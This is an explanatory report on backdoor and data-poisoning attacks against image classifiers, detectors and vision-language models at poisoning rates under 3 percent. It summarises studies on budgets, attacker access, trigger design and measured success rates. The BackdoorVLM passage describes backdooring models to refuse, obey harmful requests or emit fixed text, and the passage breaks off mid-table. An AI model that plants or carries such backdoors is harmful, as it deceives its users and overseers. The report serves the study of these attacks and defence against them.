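# Poisoning and backdoor attacks on vision models that alter under 3 percent of the training data

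## What poisoning and backdoor attacks are, and how their budgets are counted

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of a machine-learning model's training examples, or adds new ones, so that the trained model errs in a way the attacker wants. In a backdoor attack, a form of data poisoning, the model makes this error only when an input contains a chosen trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of a photograph or a particular object in the scene. On inputs without the trigger, the model performs about as well as a clean model, so ordinary testing tends to miss the tampering.

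According to NIST (2025), the US standards agency, the first known poisoning attack was in 2006, against software that generated signatures for computer worms. BadNets, the first backdoor attack through poisoned data, came in 2017 and worked on image classifiers. Researchers have since tested these attacks most often on vision models, partly because developers train them on collections too large for anyone to check by eye. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Open Images, a dataset of about 9 million scraped samples. This report covers attacks that alter less than 3 percent of the training data, a range that researchers said needed more study in a 2023 survey of 271 AI practitioners. Researchers disagree on what that percentage is a percentage of, so it helps to check this before comparing attacks.

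### The models under attack

An image classifier takes an image, as a grid of pixel values, and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck".

An object detector locates and names the objects in an image. For each object, it returns a rectangle (a bounding box), a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. This gives an attacker more outputs to target. *ODPure*, a 2026 paper on cleaning poisoned detectors, describes failures that include objects given the wrong name, objects that go undetected and "ghost" objects detected where there is nothing.

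A point-cloud classifier takes a set of points in three-dimensional space, sampled from the surface of a shape or measured by a lidar (laser) sensor, and outputs a single label, such as "chair". Detectors that work on whole lidar scans instead output three-dimensional boxes around cars and pedestrians.

### Training, and where the poison enters

Most of these models learn from labelled examples. The developer assembles N pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ), where xᵢ is an image and yᵢ its correct label. The model f has a great many adjustable numbers, its parameters θ. A loss function L measures how badly the model's answer on an example disagrees with the label, and training looks for parameters that make the total small:

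minimise over θ: Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

In practice, the training program repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples and adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. It never checks whether a label is correct. Each example contributes one term to the loss, so an attacker who controls an example controls its term. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) points out that examples the model currently gets wrong produce larger updates, so a few of them can have more influence than their number suggests.

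### Three goals

Indiscriminate poisoning is meant to lower the model's overall accuracy. An attacker might swap labels across a photo collection, marking cats as dogs and trucks as ships. NIST notes that label flipping may require changing a large percentage of the data, and that developers can usually spot the damage by watching their standard performance figures. Turner and colleagues add that large neural networks can often memorise the poisoned examples without getting worse on clean ones.

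Targeted poisoning makes the model misclassify one or a few chosen inputs, with no trigger. Suppose the attacker wants one photograph of an airplane to be classified as a frog. In a method called feature collision, the attacker makes small changes to some training images of frogs so that the network's internal representations of them are very close to its representation of that airplane. A model trained on those images then tends to classify the airplane as a frog too. The effect can be extremely narrow. When Schwarzschild and colleagues mirrored the target picture, the method's success rate fell from 92 percent to 7 percent.

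A backdoor attack trains a model to respond to a trigger that works on any input. In a simple example from *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026), the experimenters stamped a white square of 3 by 3 pixels into the bottom-right corner of some training images and changed the labels of those images to one fixed class. The model can then learn to associate the square with that class, whatever else is in the picture. The attacker has to alter the training data and later present the trigger to the model when it is in use. The second step may be easy with a physical trigger. NIST mentions face-recognition backdoors that respond to sunglasses or earrings.

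The names vary from paper to paper. "Availability" and "untargeted" attacks are usually indiscriminate ones, and "triggerless" attacks are usually targeted ones.

### Dirty labels and clean labels

The white-square attack is a dirty-label attack, meaning that its poisoned examples have wrong labels. A person looking through the data could notice that an image of a dog is labeled "airplane". In a clean-label attack, the poisoned examples keep labels that look correct. When the labels are boxes or lane lines, this is called a clean-annotation attack.

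Clean-label attacks are harder to carry out because the model can learn the correct label without using the trigger. If an image of a bird carries both a trigger and the label "bird", the model can classify it from the beak and feathers, so training does little to make it rely on the trigger. Turner and colleagues put an ordinary BadNets patch on correctly labelled images only. Even with a quarter of the target class poisoned, the attack passed 50 percent success for just one of ten classes. Clean-label attacks that work have to alter the image in ways beyond adding an ordinary patch.

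Papers define "clean-label" attacks differently. Under NIST's definition, the attacker does not control the labels, while Turner and colleagues require that the examples look correctly labelled to a human. Schwarzschild and colleagues found published "clean-label" methods that met the first definition but failed the second, including one that made an image of a cat unrecognisable. Researchers therefore often cap the change to each pixel, commonly at 8 or 16 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. This cap is separate from the poisoning budget, which counts only the examples the attacker may alter or add.

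### What the attacker controls

A poison-only attacker can change only the training data. The victim collects data from outside, some of it poisoned, and trains the model on its own machines, either from scratch or by fine-tuning (further training) an existing model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, contrasts this with outsourced training, where the attacker trains the model and hands it over. In that case, the victim never sees the training set actually used and can check only how the finished model performs.

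A limit on the share of poisoned data matters only when the attacker can poison the data but does not control training. An attacker who does the training can poison as much data as they like. Turner and colleagues point out that the original BadNets paper assumed this kind of attacker, so it did not look closely at how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Poison-only attackers can alter only the training data, but how much they know varies. Turner and colleagues mostly assume an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and training procedure. *Diversity Matters* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) assumes one who has the whole clean training set but no knowledge of the victim's model. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) assumes one who has only examples of the target class and some loosely related images from elsewhere. Attackers who cannot see the victim's model often train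 or borrow a stand-in, called a surrogate model, design the poison against it, and rely on the effect transferring to the victim's model.

### Measuring success

Two numbers appear in almost every paper. Clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on unaltered test inputs, and a backdoor attacker wants it to stay where it was. Attack success rate is the share of triggered or targeted test inputs on which the model makes the intended error. For a backdoor with trigger function T and target class t, Turner and colleagues write it as

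Pr[ f(T(x)) = t | y ≠ t ]

that is, the probability that the model answers t on a triggered image, given that the image does not really belong to t. The condition matters. A tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to any given class, so without the condition a perfectly healthy classifier would show a "success rate" of nearly 10 percent.

"Success rate" can still refer to different measurements. Some backdoors work only on images from one source class. Zeng and colleagues measured the success rates of those backdoors on that class alone, but tested their own attack on images from every class except the target. In targeted poisoning, each trained model gives one success or failure, so the rate has to be calculated across many trained models. Schwarzschild and colleagues ran 100 trials for most of their tests.

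Detectors need different measures. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) use average precision, which combines how many of the real objects a detector finds with how many of its boxes are right. For an attack that makes objects disappear, they score the detector against the true labels, so a low score means the attack worked.

Clean accuracy can hide damage to a single class. Clean-label attacks often poison only one class, and the harm may be concentrated there. When Turner and colleagues poisoned every training image of a class, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified the whole class when the trigger was absent. Zeng and colleagues therefore report accuracy on the target class as a third metric.

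### The poisoned training set and its rate

Yang and colleagues write out the poisoned set for a dirty-label backdoor in a form that serves for most of the others. Let D be the clean training set of N examples, S the list of examples the attacker selects, τ the function that applies the trigger, and t the target label. The victim trains on

D′ = (D − {(xᵢ, yᵢ) : i in S}) ∪ {(τ(xᵢ), t) : i in S}

The poisoned training set is the clean set with the selected examples replaced by their triggered and relabelled versions. A clean-label backdoor fits the same formula if the attacker selects only images that already belong to class t, because then the new label equals the old one. For targeted poisoning, τ is the small change the attacker computes for each image, and the label usually stays the same.

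The poisoning budget B is the number of examples in S, and the poisoning rate is

r = B / N

The percentage of poisoned images depends on whether they are counted against the whole dataset or a single class. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, with 5,000 in each of its 10 classes (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). The 0.04 percent rate that Yang and colleagues use comes to 20 of these images. Zeng and colleagues poison 25, which is 0.05 percent of the dataset but 0.5 percent of the class those images come from.

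| Poisoned images | Share of the CIFAR-10 training set | Share of one class |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.04% | 0.4% |
| 25 | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 300 | 0.6% | 6% |
| 1,250 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 1,500 | 3% | 30% |
| 5,000 | 10% | 100% |

The last row gives the maximum rate for a clean-label attack confined to the target class, which is that class's share of the data, since the attack can poison at most the whole class. With K classes of equal size, the limit is 1/K. This is 10 percent on CIFAR-10, 1 percent on CIFAR-100 (100 classes of 500 training images each), and 0.5 percent on Tiny-ImageNet (100,000 images over 200 classes).

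On a dataset with 34 or more equal classes, an attack that alters images from only one class always alters less than 3 percent of the training data, even if it alters every image in that class. For clean-label attacks, the share of the target class altered is therefore often more informative than the share of the whole dataset.

### Why equal percentages may not match

The easiest mistake is to confuse a percentage of one class with a percentage of the whole dataset. Turner and colleagues give their rates within a single class, so their "6 percent" is 0.6 percent of the training set. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling*, divide by the whole dataset. Comparing the two papers' percentages without converting them gives an error of a factor of ten on CIFAR-10, and a larger one on datasets with more classes.

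For object detectors, the poisoning budget can be counted in images or in objects. Chan and colleagues count images, but in two of their attacks a single poisoned image can carry a trigger on many objects, with the label of each one altered or deleted. The method in *Mask-based Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection* (2024) selects bounding boxes and also poisons any boxes that overlap them. In a dataset of 1,000 street scenes with 5,000 labelled objects, an attacker who alters 20 objects in each of 10 crowded scenes has poisoned 1 percent of the images but 4 percent of the objects. This attack falls under a 3 percent limit only if the limit applies to images. Lidar data has the same ambiguity, since one scan can contain many cars.

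Some models learn from a few labelled examples and a much larger unlabelled pool, and an attacker may poison only the pool. The budget can then be counted as a share of the pool or of the whole training set, with little difference between the two figures. If 49,000 of 50,000 images are unlabelled, 490 poisoned images are 1 percent of the pool and 0.98 percent of the whole set. The attacker cannot falsify labels in this setting, because the images in the pool have none.

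Papers also differ in whether poisoned images replace clean ones or are added to them. Yang and colleagues replace clean images, so the training set keeps its size. Chan and colleagues add poisoned images and divide their number by the original number of images. The formula in *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a backdoor defence, also includes the poisoned examples in the denominator. The two formulas give similar results at small budgets. For example, adding 1,500 images to 50,000 gives 3 percent by the first and 2.9 percent by the second. But adding images can leave a correctly labelled copy of the same picture in the training set, which works against the poisoned copy, whereas replacement removes the clean original.

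Even when papers count the same thing in the same way, a percentage doesn't show the size of the dataset. Yang and colleagues' budget of 0.25 percent of Imagenette, a small ten-class dataset, is 23 images, almost the same number as their budget of 0.04 percent of CIFAR-10. Schwarzschild and colleagues consider percentages alone inadequate for comparing attacks across datasets of different sizes.

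## How much training data outsiders can alter, and the case for studying small budgets

A poison-only attacker can alter only the training data they can access, so the poisoning rates worth studying depend on how much of a typical training set outsiders can reach. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems about this. The researchers concluded that most published attacks assume more access than real attackers have, and called for more work on attacks that use less than 3 percent of the data.

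### The survey

The anonymous questionnaire had 43 questions about the participant's background, one AI project they worked on, and security. Grosse and colleagues tested it on ten people, then recruited participants from 21 April to 6 July 2023 through personal contacts, Twitter, LinkedIn and Slack groups for AI practitioners, including one on machine-learning security. They did not pay participants or send the form to people who only used products such as ChatGPT. Of the 271 participants, 201 answered every question. About half (51.7 percent) had models in production, and 77.1 percent worked for organisations headquartered in Europe or North America.

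The researchers put the margin of error near 6 percent, at 95 percent confidence. That figure assumes a random sample, but the respondents were people who answered a post in a Slack group, so the true uncertainty is larger by an amount nobody can calculate.

### What outsiders can reach

When asked whether a third party could access the training data, 71.6 percent of participants said no, while 6.6 percent, about 18 people, said the data was open to the public. A backdoor attacker also has to present the trigger to the finished model, and only 4.7 percent of participants had systems where the training data was public and outsiders could also supply inputs.

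For vision systems, that last figure may be too low. An attacker can show a trigger to a car's camera by putting an object beside the road, without needing an account or a web form. The car's developer could still truthfully answer that third parties cannot query the model.

Outsiders can also poison a dataset they can't access if the developer collects images from websites where anyone can post. Grosse and colleagues therefore asked what fraction of the training data came from public sources such as the internet. The table shows the answers of participants whose training data was inaccessible to third parties. The right-hand column is a running total from the bottom row up.

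| Training data from public sources | Participants | Participants with at least this much |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| 1–5% | 6.6% | 42.2% |
| 5–10% | 9.1% | 35.6% |
| 10–15% | 4.1% | 26.5% |
| 25–50% | 5% | 22.4% |
| 50–75% | 7.4% | 17.4% |
| Over 75% | 10% | 10% |

These answers came from 89.3 percent of the group. The form also offered "less than 1 percent" and "I don't know", but no option between 15 and 25 percent.

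Nearly half of these developers used no public data, and 17.4 percent got more than half of their data from public sources. Companies with more mature AI projects tended to use less public data, as did people with more AI experience, though both correlations were weak (−0.24 and −0.23). Grosse and colleagues expect the share of public data to fall as more developers encounter attacks or quality problems.

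Poison in one developer's training data could also reach other developers who fine-tune the resulting model, even if their own data were clean. Of the participants, 48.1 percent fine-tuned models that someone else had trained.

### What the published attacks assumed

For the other half of the comparison, Grosse and colleagues counted papers in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey led by Cinà and Grosse that classifies around 45 attacks on vision models. The next table shows these counts beside the share of all 271 participants who had each amount of public data.

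| Training data altered, or public | Poisoning papers | Backdoor papers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | under 30.3% (estimate) |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | under 10.7% (estimate) |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| None | – | – | 30.3% |

Another 20.7 percent of participants did not answer. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021), which Grosse and colleagues added to the original 16 papers, is the only poisoning paper under 10 percent.

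By these counts, researchers mostly studied attacks that alter 10 to 30 percent of the data, the least common situation among participants. But the counts are less precise than they appear.

The column headings are misleading. The 16 "poisoning" papers match the 16 indiscriminate attacks that *Wild Patterns Reloaded* lists, and the 32 "backdoor" papers match its 22 backdoor entries plus its 10 targeted ones. Grosse and colleagues note that 10 of the 32 attacks need no trigger. The large budgets in the poisoning column therefore belong to attacks meant to ruin a model's overall accuracy, which tends to take a lot of poisoned data. The three papers above 30 percent appear to describe clean-label attacks that slightly alter most or all of the training examples.

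Cinà, Grosse and colleagues also recorded the attacks' budgets coarsely, marking each as up to 10 percent of the training set, up to 30 percent, or more. A paper that poisoned 0.1 percent of its images got the same mark as one that poisoned 9 percent, so readers can't tell from the marks how many attacks used under 3 percent. The caption doesn't explain which rate they recorded when a paper tested several.

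The questionnaire's missing option also affects the results here. The form skipped from 15 to 25 percent, so respondents had no box to tick for half of the middle range, from 10 to 30 percent. Grosse and colleagues flag their figures for this range as estimates, and the gap in the form may explain some of the scarcity they found there.

### The 3 percent line and the argument behind it

The 3 percent figure comes from one sentence in the discussion of these results. Grosse and colleagues name four "notable exceptions" that assume very small budgets and write that "more such work is needed." The exceptions are Carlini's attack on models that learn mostly from unlabelled images and attacks on lane detectors (Han and colleagues, 2022), object detectors (Ma and colleagues, 2022) and point-cloud classifiers (Xiang and colleagues, 2021).

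The 3 percent line is a convenient boundary that describes the four papers the researchers had in mind, and there is no evidence that anything changes there. Their survey does not single out 3 percent. Its nearest answer option was 1 to 5 percent, and for future work the researchers recommend studying attacks on systems where less than 10 percent of the training data can be altered.

Their case for small budgets can be set out in five steps:

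1. A poison-only attacker can alter only the training data that outsiders can reach.
2. In most organisations, outsiders cannot reach the final training set. They can reach at most the part that comes from public sources, and often there is little or none of it.
3. Most published attacks alter 10 percent of the data or more.
4. Those attacks therefore reveal little about the risk to systems where an attacker can alter only a few percent.
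5. Attacks with small budgets do exist, so those systems may be vulnerable, and researchers should study them more.

Another reason to study small budgets is that attackers weigh the gain from an attack against the resources it requires. Grosse and colleagues argue that attacks needing few resources reveal the most about real weaknesses. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* had already made a related criticism of indiscriminate attacks that alter most of a training set. Developers often gather data from the open web or from many different users, so in many applications an attacker would struggle to control a large part of it.

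### How many systems a given budget fits

Grosse and colleagues give the example of an attack that needs to alter 5 percent of the training data, and they report two figures for the share of participants' systems it could affect. The first, 20.4 percent, covers systems where some of the training data is public, but less than 10 percent. The attack may work on these systems, though in some of them an attacker could alter less than 5 percent of the data. The second, 40.6 percent, covers systems where an attacker could alter at least 5 percent.

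The paper does not show how the 40.6 percent was calculated, but the two groups must overlap. Excluding participants who used no public data, didn't answer or were under 10 percent leaves 28.6 percent of the sample. To reach 40.6 percent, the count must include participants between 5 and 10 percent, who are also in the 20.4 percent. The 40.6 percent figure is the better measure of the attack's reach, because an attack that needs to alter 5 percent of the data also works where the attacker can alter 50 percent.

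The same reasoning weakens the comparison between papers and practice. An attack that alters 20 percent of the data fits any system where outsiders can alter at least that much. This includes systems where they can alter 60 or 80 percent, which the survey found to be more common than those where they can alter between 10 and 30 percent. The attack's relevance therefore depends on how many systems lie at or above its requirement, as shown in the right-hand column of the first table. If attackers could alter all public data, an attack needing 10 percent would fit 26.5 percent of that group, and an attack needing 1 percent would fit 42.2 percent. Cutting the budget to a tenth thus makes the attack relevant to about 1.6 times as many systems. That gain is worthwhile, but much smaller than the claim that most papers study rare settings would suggest.

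Of course, attackers can't alter all public data. A developer who takes 60 percent of a dataset from the web has taken it from thousands of sites and people, and any one attacker controls a sliver of that. Write p for the public share of the training data and a for the share of the public part that the attacker controls. The highest poisoning rate the attacker can reach is then

r = a × p

If a is 10 percent, which is generous, an attack that needs 1 percent of the training data requires p to be at least 10 percent, which is true for 26.5 percent of the group. An attack that needs 5 percent requires p to be at least 50 percent, which is true for 17.4 percent. An attack that needs 10 percent works only if the entire dataset is public, which is true for at most the 10 percent of participants in the bottom row, and probably far fewer. If a is 1 percent, no attack that needs more than 1 percent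 of the training data can work against any participant.

Nobody has measured what share of the training data outsiders can alter for the systems in the survey. For large web collections, that share is probably tiny. Carlini mentions an image classifier trained on a billion pictures scraped from Instagram, where an attacker would have to post 10 million pictures to control 1 percent of the data. The review *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) estimates that it would cost roughly $60 to poison just 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of about 400 million captioned web images.

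The survey's biggest flaw is that it uses the public origin of data as a stand-in for attacker access. Correcting this flaw strengthens the case for studying small budgets, because one attacker controls only a small part of the public web. That fact supports the case much better than the survey's headline comparison of brackets, which supports it only weakly.

Quality checks also limit how much poisoned data reaches training, since a developer who filters scraped images will discard some of the poisoned ones. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what checks companies apply to public data. They asked participants to rate how easily they could judge the quality of their training data, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the answers clustered around 50 and carried too little information to use.

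### How far to trust the answers

Participants reported on themselves, often from memory, and could answer the questions on public data with educated guesses. Those with several projects were told to pick one, "for example your favorite", which may not be the most exposed.

Practitioners may also have overlooked some of the ways outsiders could alter their data. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) cites an earlier study of 72 participants by Boenisch and colleagues, who found that machine-learning practitioners had low awareness of security and privacy threats because they put functionality first. A developer with those priorities might describe a dataset as inaccessible because it sits on a private server, without thinking of the contractor who labels it. Grosse and colleagues concede that their results cover only the channels practitioners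 know about and that the real exposure may be higher.

Recruiting through a Slack group focused on security could have biased the sample toward careful companies. The researchers found no significant correlation between a participant's knowledge of AI security and either access to the training data or the share of it from public sources, which partly eases this concern. Geographic bias is harder to dismiss, because almost half of the participants lived in Northern or Southern Europe and only 2.5 percent of their companies had headquarters in East Asia.

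A more basic problem for vision models is that Grosse and colleagues compared papers about vision with practitioners from every branch of AI. More than half of the participants worked with inputs of between 10 and 1,000 features. Even a CIFAR-10 picture, at 32 by 32 pixels in three colours, has 3,072 values, so many of these people were probably working with tabular data. Roughly one in eleven companies was a car maker or a supplier to one. The survey provides no separate access figures for people who train image classifiers or detectors. They could well depend on scraped data more than the average participant does, or much less if they run their own fleets of cameras.

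All of this also describes the situation in mid-2023. Grosse and colleagues warned that usage would change and called for tracking it.

### Whether researchers had neglected small budgets

Two years before the survey, by contrast, Carlini limited his attacker to less than 1 percent of the unlabelled data and justified this as the value "consistently used in data poisoning for over ten years". He cited four earlier works, two on indiscriminate poisoning and two on clean-label attacks. His own attack succeeded in many settings with 0.1 percent.

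This is hard to reconcile with a literature in which 36 of 49 attacks alter 10 percent or more. The two accounts differ partly because they cover different work. One of Carlini's examples is an attack on a spam filter, which a survey of vision attacks would leave out. But neither account is a proper count of budgets. Carlini cited a few well-known precedents to justify an experimental setting, and the marks in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* do not distinguish 1 percent from 10.

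Grosse and colleagues' list of exceptions was incomplete. Turner and colleagues (2019) and Zeng and colleagues (2022) had already tested budgets below 1 percent of the training set, and the 2019 paper is among the 32 in the backdoor column.

*Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier backdoor research as focused mostly on poisoning rates of 5 percent or lower, on the grounds that outsiders can influence only a little of the data. This is also an impression not backed by a count, and it comes from work on language models. Still, the claim that researchers had neglected small budgets looks weak for backdoors in image classifiers. It is more believable for lane detectors, object detectors and point clouds, where Grosse and colleagues could point to only one example each.

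### Arguments for other priorities

Some attackers can alter a large share of the data. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) covers models that predict numbers, often from sensor readings. Companies tend to buy sensors from a few suppliers, so many devices share a vulnerability, and an attacker who has broken into one can compromise the rest with almost no extra effort. The same could apply to a fleet of identical cameras or lidar units. The r = a × p calculation assumes that data comes from many independent sources, so it fails when one flaw lets an attacker compromise all of them.

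An attacker who trains the model can poison as much of the data as they like, so *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* argues for testing defences at high poisoning rates as well as low ones. A defence that works when 1 percent of the data is poisoned may fail at 50 percent, which matters to anyone who receives a finished model from a stranger. The argument for studying small budgets still holds for outsiders, but a high poisoning rate in a paper is not necessarily a mistake.

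In *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development*, He, Xing and colleagues (2025) review the threat models used in attacks on large language models and object that most just assume the attacker can insert or modify data. They argue that in practice developers filter web text for safety and quality before training on it, and produce or supervise much of the later training data themselves. They want researchers to demonstrate how poison would get in, for instance through weaknesses in web crawling, before measuring its effects.

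If they are right, shrinking the budget is not enough to make an attack realistic, because an attack that needs only 20 images is no threat if the attacker cannot get any into the training data. The objection is weaker for vision models trained on scraped photographs, where the attacker has an obvious way to add images, than for models trained on pictures from a company's own cameras. But it applies to any paper that picks a low percentage and assumes the attacker has access.

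Known incidents show that outsiders do try to feed bad data to AI systems, but not what percentage of a training set real attackers manage to alter. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a memorandum for an Israeli security think tank, presents four cases. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up abusive behaviour from users in 2016, and a Russian-linked network has been planting material where language models may absorb it. The other two were researchers' demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and LAION and one on predicting doses of the drug warfarin. None of the four is an attack on a deployed image classifier or detector. The closest example in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* is a group of extremists who uploaded mislabelled pictures to corrupt Google's image search.

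*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and that success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the data. If vision models behave the same way, adding millions of clean images would give developers little protection, and the number of images an outsider could insert would be a more useful measure than the percentage.

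## What a small share of poisoned data can and cannot change

An attacker who can only alter training data needs to poison far less of it to plant a backdoor than to lower a model's overall accuracy. In *Boosting Backdoor Attack with A Learnable Poisoning Sample Selection Strategy*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) poisoned 108 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10. The classifier then made the intended error on about 63 percent of triggered images but still classified about 94 percent of ordinary images correctly. This difference comes from how training adds up the losses on individual examples.

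### How a network learns a trigger

Two triggers from 2017 serve as the standard ones in experiments on image classifiers. BadNets puts a small patch on the image, usually in a corner. Blended mixes a second picture faintly into the whole image, often a cartoon of Hello Kitty. In *BackdoorVLM* (2025), a benchmark of backdoor attacks on models that handle both images and text, the mixing strength is 0.2, so each poisoned image x̃ combines the original x and the cartoon k as

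x̃ = 0.8x + 0.2k

The usual versions of both are dirty-label attacks with a single target class.

Suppose a network has already learned to sort ordinary images, and 250 of its 50,000 training images have a patch and the false label "airplane". The usual loss on one example is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to that example's label. A clean image with p = 0.99 has a loss of 0.01, while a patched dog labelled "airplane" might have p = 0.01 and a loss of 4.6. At these values, the poisoned images are 0.5 percent of the data but contribute about 70 percent of the total loss, so fitting them would reduce that loss substantially.

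Although the network could memorise the 250 poisoned images labelled "airplane" individually, they all share the patch, and each one pushes the parameters toward linking the patch with "airplane". Their other features, such as fur or wheels, vary from image to image, so the pushes from those features partly cancel.

The network can learn to label any image containing the patch as an airplane without raising its loss on the clean images, because none of them contains the patch. If the attacker had chosen blue sky as the trigger, many clean images of birds and ships under blue skies would be counterexamples to the rule.

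Results on a harder version of the attack fit this explanation. In an "all-to-all" attack, the trigger shifts each image to the next class in the list. The patch is as visible as in the single-target version, but the network has to learn a more complicated rule that combines the patch with what the picture shows. With 108 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, BadNets succeeded 63 percent of the time with a single target class and 0.9 percent in the all-to-all version. With 432 images, the figures were 89 and 76 percent.

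In *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective*, Wang, Kundu and colleagues (2023) treat the trigger as a fixed shift added to the input and show mathematically that it works best in the direction in which clean data vary least. If clean data do not vary at all in some direction, a trigger in that direction succeeds however faint it is, provided that the poisoning rate stays fixed as the dataset grows. Photographs make up only a small part of all possible pixel grids, so images plausibly have such directions, or close approximations. This helps explain why triggers that people cannot see can work.

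### Success rates with randomly chosen images

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues give unusually detailed figures for poisoning less than 1 percent of the training data. They replaced randomly chosen images with poisoned versions, trained a ResNet-34 network for 100 epochs (passes through the data), and averaged three runs. The table shows the attack success rates for a single target class.

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended |
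|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 27 | 0.054% | 1% | 9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 0.108% | 2% | 24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 108 | 0.216% | 63% | 51% |
| CIFAR-10 | 216 | 0.432% | 82% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 432 | 0.864% | 89% | 89% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99 | 0.198% | 8% | 38% |
| CIFAR-100 | 198 | 0.396% | 37% | 60% |
| CIFAR-100 | 297 | 0.594% | 51% | 69% |
| CIFAR-100 | 396 | 0.792% | 60% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | 495 | 0.99% | 65% | 81% |
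| Tiny-ImageNet | 199 | 0.199% | 5% | 67% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 398 | 0.398% | 37% | 79% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 597 | 0.597% | 43% | 85% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 796 | 0.796% | 49% | 88% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 995 | 0.995% | 61% | 90% |

On CIFAR-10, BadNets has almost no effect when the attacker poisons 54 images, but it works most of the time with 108. Blended becomes effective more gradually, and it has some effect with too few poisoned images for BadNets to have any. On the two datasets with more classes, Blended is more effective than BadNets at every poisoning rate.

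Near the threshold, results also vary from run to run. BadNets' average attack success rate of 5 percent on Tiny-ImageNet has a standard deviation of 6 points, so the backdoor probably took hold in some runs and not in others, and an attacker who poisons that little data can't rely on getting the average result.

These results are for unselected images and off-the-shelf triggers. Choosing the images more carefully raises most of the figures, but barely helps at the lowest poisoning budgets. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because a few copies of a fixed trigger pattern contain too little information to plant a backdoor, whichever images carry them.

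### Why papers disagree about the minimum rate

*Research on Impact of Backdoor Poisoning Ratio on Deep Learning Model* (2025) also uses CIFAR-10 and gives a "necessary poisoning ratio" of 0.2 to 0.3, apparently meaning 20 to 30 percent of the data. Attack success in that study rose to about 81 percent. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues reached 82 percent with BadNets by poisoning 0.43 percent of the data, a share around fifty times smaller.

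Differences between the models may explain part of the gap. The network in the 2025 study classified only 71 to 73 percent of clean images correctly, against about 94 percent for the ResNet-34, so it was probably smaller or trained for less time. A network that fits its clean data poorly may also fail to learn a rare pattern. "Necessary" is also a poor word for a ratio that the study recommends as a good balance between attack success and clean accuracy.

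The minimum share of poisoned data also depends on the success rate the attack must reach. BadNets needs to poison about 0.2 percent of CIFAR-10 to reach 50 percent success, and even 0.86 percent falls just short of 90 percent success.

The strength of the trigger matters at least as much as the share of poisoned data. Wang, Kundu and colleagues varied the brightness of a BadNets patch on CIFAR-10 and found that the backdoor worked on 87 percent of triggered images at a pixel value of 15 out of 255, and on 99 percent at 30. *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) replaces the single minimum poisoning rate with a "budget curve", which shows the weakest trigger that reaches a chosen success rate at each poisoning rate. This is better because an attacker can often make up for fewer poisoned images with a more conspicuous trigger. But in tests for *RPP* (2026), a method for detecting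 poisoned examples, every attack struggled when the experimenters restricted both the poisoning budget and the size of the trigger.

An attack's success can depend on the dataset's classes even when the percentage and number of poisoned images stay the same. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 have the same number of training images, all the same size, but about a hundred poisoned images gave BadNets 63 percent success on CIFAR-10 and 8 percent on CIFAR-100. The attack did worse on CIFAR-100 even though poisoned images made up a larger share of the target class. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 500 genuine training images, so 99 poisoned ones are about a sixth of everything labelled with the target class, compared with about 2 percent on CIFAR-10. The reason for the lower success is unclear. Class imbalance is a further complication. *RPP* describes extremely imbalanced datasets on which a poisoning rate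 of 0.3 percent gave more than 95 percent success.

Data augmentation, in which the training program randomly crops, shifts or mirrors images, presumably also affects how much poisoned data an attack needs. A crop can remove a trigger patch in the corner but not an overlay that covers the whole picture. Papers that use different augmentation could therefore report different minimum poisoning rates for the same trigger.

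### A case where 1 percent was too little

*BackdoorVLM* shows how much an attack's result can depend on the trigger and the training. The researchers fine-tuned two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which take an image and a written instruction and answer in text. They used 20,000 clean examples and 200 poisoned ones, so about 1 percent of the data was poisoned. They tried to plant five behaviours: refusing to answer, adding a fixed phrase, obeying harmful requests, calling a car a banana, and describing the Mona Lisa whatever the picture showed.

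They then repeated the test on LLaVA for the image triggers that had done poorly, using 1,000 poisoned examples, about 5 percent of the training data. The table gives the success rates for both amounts of poisoned data. The SIG trigger is a faint wave pattern across the whole image.

| Behaviour | BadNets, 1% → 5% | Blended, 1% → 5% | SIG, 1% → 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer | 0% → 99% | 97% → 99% | 0% → 99% |
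| Add a fixed phrase | 0% → 98% | 94% → 97% | 0% → 100% |
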